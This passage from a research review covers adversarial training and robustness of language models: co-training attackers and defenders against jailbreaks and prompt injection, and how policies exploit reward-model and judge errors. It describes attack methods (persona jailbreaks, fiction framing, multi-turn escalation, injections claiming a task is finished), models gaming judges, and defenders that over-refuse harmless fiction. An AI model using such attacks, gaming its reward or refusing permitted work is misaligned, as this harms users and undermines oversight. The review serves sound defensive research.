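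In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how the results change with model size. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. This gave a clear measure of success even for models too small to hold a conversation.

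Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

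Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training made models of every size more robust. They trained in rounds, each time adding 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool of training examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

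The researchers then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. When they plotted attacker compute against defender compute on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

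However, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from small classifiers, and it could be wrong in either direction. The defence used GCG to generate attacks during training, and the researchers note that using attacks on embeddings or activations, which need less compute, might improve the defender's position.

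Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would need about four times as much adversarial training, so the defence would take up a shrinking share of total training computation as models grow. This estimate is for a fixed target and does not account for attackers who also use more computation.

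More computation also did not make up for searching over the wrong attacks. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the string was slightly before the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When it was at the start, no model of any size was reliably robust.

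## Experiments that train an attacker and a defender together

Searches over tokens, embeddings and activations stay close to the original request. Co-training uses a language model as the attacker, which can search more widely because it can recast the same request as a story or a work assignment. The equilibrium theorem describes the outcome if the attacker and defender both play perfectly, but only experiments can show how close real training comes to it.

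### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues have a single model play both sides. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The rest only look similar, such as a request for a program that reads public ones.
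2. Pass half of the seeds to the defender unchanged. For the other half, instruct the model to act as the attacker and rewrite the prompt. It should make a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious, while keeping the original intent.
3. Have the same model respond as the defender. In each role it reasons in a chain of thought that stays hidden from the other role.
4. Ask a judge, a small classifier called WildGuard, whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
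5. Update the shared weights by reinforcement learning, using the rewards from both roles.

The defender's reward has one term for harmlessness and one for refusing or answering appropriately. If each term is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Request | Defender's response | Harmlessness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Deflects safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
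| Harmful | Complies | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Answers safely | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same total with the sign reversed.

On a plainly harmful request, this reward favours a refusal over a safe deflection, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's safe completions encourage. On an ambiguous request, it can favour a cautious answer that is safe whether or not the request is harmful. If the model estimates a probability $p$ that the request is harmful, refusing earns $2p$ on average, answering in full earns $2-4p$, and the cautious answer earns $2-2p$. At $p=0.3$ these averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4. The cautious answer earns more than the full one whenever $p$ is above zero, and more than refusing whenever $p$ is below one half.

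The table also doesn't reward quality, so a vague reply to a benign request earns as much as an excellent one. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of the original model's own answers. The win rate of Qwen2.5 14B (an open model) against GPT-4o's answers fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without these examples, but was 38.1% with them. The reward can't fully explain the drop, though, because a version trained without hidden reasoning or the extra examples still had a win rate of 37.7%.

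Another part of the attacker's reward creates a less obvious weakness. The reward rises if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and falls if the label changes. This stops the attacker from swapping a harmful request for a harmless one, but it also gives the highest reward to prompts that fool the defender and not the judge. The same judge, used as an input filter, could in principle block many of those prompts. The defender gets less practice on attacks that would fool both, where trained-in robustness would add the most to a filter.

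### What self-play adds

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them fixed sets of prompts and three automated attacks. The table shows attack success rates on three of the fixed sets before and after training. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The last column shows how many harmless requests worded like jailbreaks the model answered.

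| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 51.7% → 33.0% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
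| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 93.7% → 39.6% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The abstract mentions safety improvements of up to 95%. Llama's rate fell by about that much on plainly worded requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, the rate usually fell by a third to a half, and over a third of WildJailbreak attacks still worked on all three Qwen models.

Self-play made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With a defender that kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. Until the defender learns to resist a successful tactic, the attacker is rewarded for repeating it.

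The benefit for the defender was narrower. The fairest comparison is with a model that received the same extra fine-tuning but trained only on fixed prompts. Across the four models that had kept their refusals, self-play lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than fixed-prompt training did. On HarmBench and DAN, the two methods differed by at most two points. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, so the clearest gain came on attacks related to the training data.

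Hidden reasoning mattered most for Llama. Without it, self-play cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 85.2% when it could reason first. The extra fine-tuning also raised attack success against Qwen2.5 14B, from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN.

Liu and colleagues also tried two of the earlier methods on the same models. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful responses, but Llama then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests. Circuit breakers kept Qwen2.5 7B useful but barely changed its resistance to one set of adversarial prompts. Both methods did much better in earlier tests on other models, so these results may be due as much to the settings as to the methods.

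### Separate models and pairwise comparisons

Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame partly in response to Self-RedTeam. They trained the attacker and the defender as separate models because a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy. They also worried that with shared weights, training for one role would affect the other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. Even with separate models, the standard Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed.

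AdvGame's judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. Language models score single responses inconsistently but are better at choosing between two, and Paulus and colleagues expected comparisons to be harder to exploit. At each training step, the attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt and the defender responds twice to each. The judge picks the better response to each version, and the defender learns from these choices through a form of DPO. The judge then compares the two versions by their winning responses, so the attacker gets credit only for prompts that succeed against the defender's better response.

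AdvGame sets the attacker's goals by swapping the defender's goals for harmful and harmless requests. If it negated the defender's reward instead, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. Self-RedTeam's reward table has this problem only for harmful requests, where a gibberish reply would lower the defender's total from 2 to 0. A gibberish reply to a benign request would still earn the defender 2, unless the judge mistook it for a refusal.

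Paulus and colleagues compared the original models with both methods. The first four rows of the table show attack success rates on fixed prompts, and Arena-Hard tests how well a model answers difficult ordinary requests.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
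| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

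AdvGame made Qwen far more robust than Self-RedTeam did, with little loss of usefulness. Results on Llama were more mixed. The model did well on XSTest, but it still failed on 42% of DAN prompts and refused 30% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen but had to train their own for Llama. Their Llama version answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues had reported. The two teams also used different judges.

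Paulus and colleagues changed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen to find out which ones matter. One of these parts is a running average of each model's recent weights, which AdvGame uses when generating prompts and responses to make training steadier.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker never learns to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
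| Judge gives scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Although co-training is defined by an attacker that learns, stopping the attacker from learning hurt results less than any other change tested. It still wrote new prompts throughout training, so the defender never faced a fixed list. Most of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam on these tests therefore seems to come from a more reliable training signal and steadier updates, and less from the attacker and defender learning against each other.

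### Co-training with GRPO

Paulus and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and found it unstable. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got it to work. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If four attacks earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all four fail, the model learns nothing from them.

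Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before co-training begins, because a weak attacker fails almost every time and neither model gets a useful signal. The two models then take turns training for ten steps each. The attacker's reward has several parts, such as whether the defender complied and whether the prompt kept to its objective. A part that ranges from 0 to 1 would dominate one that ranges only from 0.4 to 0.5, so the researchers normalise each part within the group before adding them.

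Models needed training to attack well. After training, the best attacker succeeded on about 90% of requests against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, while models that had only lost their refusals succeeded on at most 55%.

Training against the strongest attacker produced the strongest defender. When Qwen2.5 7B trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, attack success rates on fixed prompts fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the WildJailbreak rate fell only to 31.7%. However, training against the larger attacker made the defender refuse harmless WildJailbreak requests more often, 11.2% of the time compared with 4.4%.

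Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer more XSTest requests than AdvGame's (93.6% or 95.6%, compared with 81.2%), but the difference comes from how the two teams ran the test. Their paper takes AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 82.4% for the untrained Qwen model. The same model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. Each method lost two points or less from its own baseline.

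The gains also varied between runs. Over three random seeds, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% for the full method and 32.1% without the attacker's early training, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The attacker's prompts also became much less varied as training went on. Two techniques for keeping its word choice unpredictable did not fix this, because it kept using the same basic approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may explain the weak result on DAN, whose persona prompts were unlike anything the attacker wrote.

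### Attack types that were not in training

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested directly whether a defender resists kinds of attack it never trained on. Their attacker gets an instruction to rewrite a request while keeping its intent, but no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward is

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

- $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise.
- $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 0 to 1.
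- $I$ rates how fully the response serves the original request, also from 0 to 1.

A detailed answer with $s=c=0.8$ that fulfills only half of the original request gets a reward of 0.4. Because the reward is a product, the attacker can't score well by weakening the request until the defender complies.

The researchers trained the two models in turns. They collected rewrites that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the defender on about 800 of them and 800 plainly harmful requests. After training with GRPO alone, the defender refused only 48% of the rewrites, because the responses in a group were usually all refusals or all compliant. So the researchers sampled many responses, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the defender on those, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers.

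They tested the result with five established attacks on two sets of 100 harmful requests. The attacks included TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks through mutation and selection, and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques. Scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Attack | BeaverTails requests | JailbreakBench requests |
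|---|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 0.629 → 0.451 | 0.705 → 0.565 |
| TAP | 0.575 → 0.310 | 0.501 → 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 → 0.304 | 0.509 → 0.128 |
| PAP | 0.472 → 0.241 | 0.646 → 0.298 |
| Translation into little-used languages | 0.091 → 0.079 | 0.040 → 0.115 |

The average fell by 43.2%. When the researchers repeated the training with attacks produced by PAIR, it fell by only 28.6%. Two further rounds of attack and defence raised the reduction to 76.0%.

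After the first round of training, the defender still refused just 11% of PAIR's attacks on JailbreakBench, the same as before. The score fell only because the defender's harmful answers became less specific and convincing.

The defender also learned to refuse many harmless requests. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Its XSTest answer rate was 96% for questions about public figures, 76% for requests for definitions, 24% for figurative language, and 8% (two out of 25) for harmless requests set in games or stories. Its score for general conversation on MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

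Markasserithodi and colleagues see this over-refusal partly as a strength, because most jailbreaks in circulation use fiction or role-play. Their attacker found that such framings worked, and the defender learned to refuse them. But a defender that reacts to fiction is responding to a feature that often accompanies harmful requests rather than to the harm itself, much as R2D2 learned to refuse commands. The choice of harmless examples probably contributed. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker disguises harmless requests too, so the defender is also trained on suspiciously worded requests that it should answer. CHASE used ordinary harmless requests, so its defender got no such training.

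### When more attacks give less protection

Similar problems arise with prompt injection. Agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack in an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), according to Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026). *PIPETTE* compares two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

Both attackers trained on the same 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of them against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. then trained defenders on each set of injections, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on correct behaviour. They tested the defenders on 40 other tasks with three attacks not seen in training, and reported the success rate of the most successful attack. The last column shows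 their own attacker, which is rewarded for finding new strategies.

| Defender | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four cases. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks out of 40. The first is large, at 19 tasks compared with 11, but it isn't statistically significant by conventional standards if the two results are independent. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of all, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and produced the most robust defenders, so the experiment doesn't show that more attacks are harmful in themselves.

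He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Most of the injections were not exact copies, but many reworded the same trick, such as telling the agent that its task was already finished. Both older attackers include a reward or bonus for variety that depends on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that it could earn credit for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

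To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues use a language model to describe how each injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm then finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce these descriptions. For any new injection, a grader rates how fully the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. The attacker's extra reward is

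$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{rating})$$

A successful injection earns a reward of 0.1 if its rating is 0.9, which means the known strategies almost fully explain it. One with a rating of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed injection earns nothing. The researchers update the set of strategies regularly, so a new trick soon earns little or no reward.

They also used the rating to measure how well each collection explained a separate set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the explanation, but nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and the collections differed in size and sampling method.

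Other evidence suggests that training on a few attack strategies can work almost as well as training on more. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained an agent on either three or six ways of wrapping an injection. Training on three reduced the attack success rate from 37.19% to 26.92%, and training on six reduced it to 25.45%. The benefit of adding strategies probably depends on how much they differ from those already in the set.

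PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets zero reward if it obeys an injection, and also if it ignores the injection but gives up on the task. The reward gives no sign of which mistake it made. He and colleagues therefore add a reward for each token:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

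A token that is ten times as likely under the first instruction gets about 2.3 points, before the method centres and limits the values. The agent needs neither instruction after training. When nobody attacked it, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after training with the full method, compared with 61.86% before this training and 59.79% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same attacks.

PIPETTE's attacker works only against the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that first appear in the hardened one, and the method is not strictly co-training. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents in successive rounds against updated attackers. On tasks that the original agent completed without an attack, three generations of attackers made it fail 39.8% to 46.0% of the time. After the third round of training, the range was 30.6% to 39.1%. Some of these failures are random variation, but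 the gain is still modest.

### Attackers from outside the training loop

Results on fixed prompts are a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who can adjust. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded against seven agents on at most 4% of tasks, but on 31% to 95% once an attacker could revise them up to 64 times. Developers tested every co-training method on at least one attack that its own attacker had not produced, and for three methods they ran automated searches for attacks directly against the finished models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defender only on fixed benchmarks.

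| Method and model | Outside attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7B | X-Teaming | 88% | 80% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |
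| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6 27B | TAP, for injections | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6 27B | Genetic search, for injections | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| PIPETTE, GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic search, for injections | 92.5% | 10.0% |

X-Teaming plans a conversation that approaches the harmful goal over several turns. It succeeded on 62% to 80% of 50 requests against the three Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only a single prompt, so training never exposed the defender to gradual attacks.

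Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam by running PAIR against the published Qwen2.5 7B model. They found that training had reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 37.2%, a proportionally much smaller drop than Liu and colleagues had measured. They were comparing the model with their own method but had no part in training it.

AdvGame withstood readable attacks well, but GCG attacks succeeded slightly more often against it than against Self-RedTeam (25.3% compared with 23.4%). GCG uses strings of nonsense that are unlike anything AdvGame's own attacker writes.

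PIPETTE faced the most persistent attackers, with around 250 attempts per task. Zorz points out that simple attacks had already broken all 40 test tasks on an undefended Qwen3-4B, which makes the low rates more impressive. But 5% of 40 tasks is only two tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. The attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often.

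He and colleagues distinguish attackers who only refine their attempts from those who also design their attack around the defence. The searches in the table only refine attempts. Paulus and colleagues ran theirs at default settings, and He and colleagues used public instructions that did not mention PIPETTE. For instance, an attacker who knew that CHASE's defender reacts to fiction would have an obvious reason to try something other than fiction.

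## Experiments on the reward model itself

Reinforcement learning for safety depends on a judge (a reward model, a prompted language model or a safety classifier) that scores or compares responses. If the judge gives a harmful response a high score, training makes that response more likely. A model can still be safer than its judge, for example if it learns to refuse a whole class of requests and so never produces the responses that the judge gets wrong. But the reward doesn't favour this outcome, and longer training gives the model more chances to find the judge's errors.

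### How a small error grows

Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request half the time and complies half the time. The judge recognises 98% of the harmful responses and scores them 0. It mistakes the other 2% for safe, helpful answers and scores them 1. A refusal scores 0.5. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then gives the following shares, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation:

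| Optimisation | Refusals | Harmful, caught by judge | Harmful, missed by judge | All harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| $\beta=1$ | 61.4% | 36.5% | 2.0% | 38.6% |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 75.5% | 6.1% | 18.4% | 24.5% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 25.2% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At first, training makes the model safer. Then the harmful responses that the judge misses become more common, until almost all of the model's responses are harmful. A developer who relied on the judge would see only the third column, where harm falls steadily to zero.

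The reversal happens because a harmful response that the judge misses scores higher than a refusal. If both scored 1, the harmful share would settle at about 2%, and further optimisation would not lower it. Real training can reinforce a missed response only after sampling it, so very rare errors may do no damage. However, an attacker can look for prompts on which the judge often makes errors.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

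*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall on ordinary instructions. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

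Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed these curves, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Its curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

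Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak true score. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

More preference data also has sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

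$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$ and a large enough $K$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 21%. A law of the same form fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes average reward, though, and an attacker is interested in the prompts where the reward model is at its worst.

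### Wording, format and apologies

Some of the errors that training can exploit are simple. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, that should not have affected which of two responses was better. In RewardBench's maths questions, every correct response had its answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Like SecAlign's model, which had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, this one had partly learned to rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer.

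As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The training also made the model more robust to other kinds of change, and using it to choose responses improved their quality. On safety prompts, the new model lost less accuracy to the changes than the standard one (5.8 percentage points compared with 9.2), but it was less accurate on both the original prompts (78.9% compared with 84.6%) and the altered ones (73.1% compared with 75.3%). Its accuracy was probably lower because its training data had no examples specifically about safety.

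Apologies can bias language models that judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of a response and asked 11 language models which version was safer. The rest of the response was unchanged, so the right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic comparison between two models' responses, an apology shifted the win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29. Agreement with human ratings did not predict which judges would resist these biases. A model trained on a judge like this could raise its reward by apologising and then complying with a harmful request. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

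Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the writing style of responses could increase the share of harmful ones a safety judge failed to catch by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered responses to fool the judges, some judges classified all of the harmful ones as safe.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an error of this kind ruined a real training run. The judge was supposed to check a model's answers to reasoning questions against a reference solution. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution", and the judge kept marking them correct. Other judges had the same weakness, and GPT-4o accepted responses containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time.

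Zhao and colleagues fixed the judge by adding 20,000 examples to the 160,000 it was trained on. Each new example was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The new judge almost never accepted an empty answer, even of kinds missing from its training examples, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's. But the researchers knew what to fix only because the training run had failed so visibly. It would be much harder to notice a model that had learned to give harmful answers in a style the judge rewarded.

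### Adversarial training for the judge

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors before using it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method for this called Adv-RM. It trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ overrates, using a second reward model $R_2$ for comparison. The attacker's reward is

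$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\qquad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

and a lower value otherwise. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the prompt. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and both reward models have an average score of 0. A response that scores 1 from $R_1$ and −2 from $R_2$ earns the attacker 21 points, while one that scores 3 from both earns −27. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

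The method then repairs the target:

1. Keep the responses that score above the threshold and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
2. Pair each with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary one as better. No human has to check the pairs.
3. Add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

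In attacks on three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed in 79% to 100% of cases that the attacker's response was worse than the one it had outscored. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. For one of the three, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors, while people confirmed 83%, perhaps because Llama overrated the attacker's responses too.

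In later RLHF, the repaired reward models let training continue for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

These experiments concerned general helpfulness. The repaired reward model scored 85.1% on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.4% before the repair, and nobody tested whether models trained with it were harder to jailbreak. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss harmful responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacker receives little reward for finding them. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar.

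A successor, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), keeps the reward model fixed. It trains one model to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the auditor's output controls how much of the reward counts. The method reduced flattery, padding and cheating on coding tasks, but the experiments did not include jailbreaks.

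### Judges in robustness tests

Judges' errors also distort measurements of robustness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

That figure makes judges look worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for how many of the flagged responses were really harmful, a count of 1,437, which would be 22%, and a share of 78%. Still, comparisons between strong attacks or defences depend on the difficult cases. One attack makes thousands of slightly altered attempts and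 counts as successful if the judge flags any one of them. It looked like the strongest attack on one model, but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman sent the same 250 harmful prompts to seven open models without filters and measured success in three ways. One rule counted any response as a success if it had at least 50 characters and no standard refusal phrase. The language model Phi-4 also classified the responses by content, which gave one success rate for those that were at least partly harmful and another for those that were clearly harmful.

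| Model | Simple rule | At least partly harmful | Clearly harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 has the worst result in the first column and the best in the last. Much of the difference arises because the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, including at least 49 from Llama 3.1. Without those, the model's rate would be about 21%.

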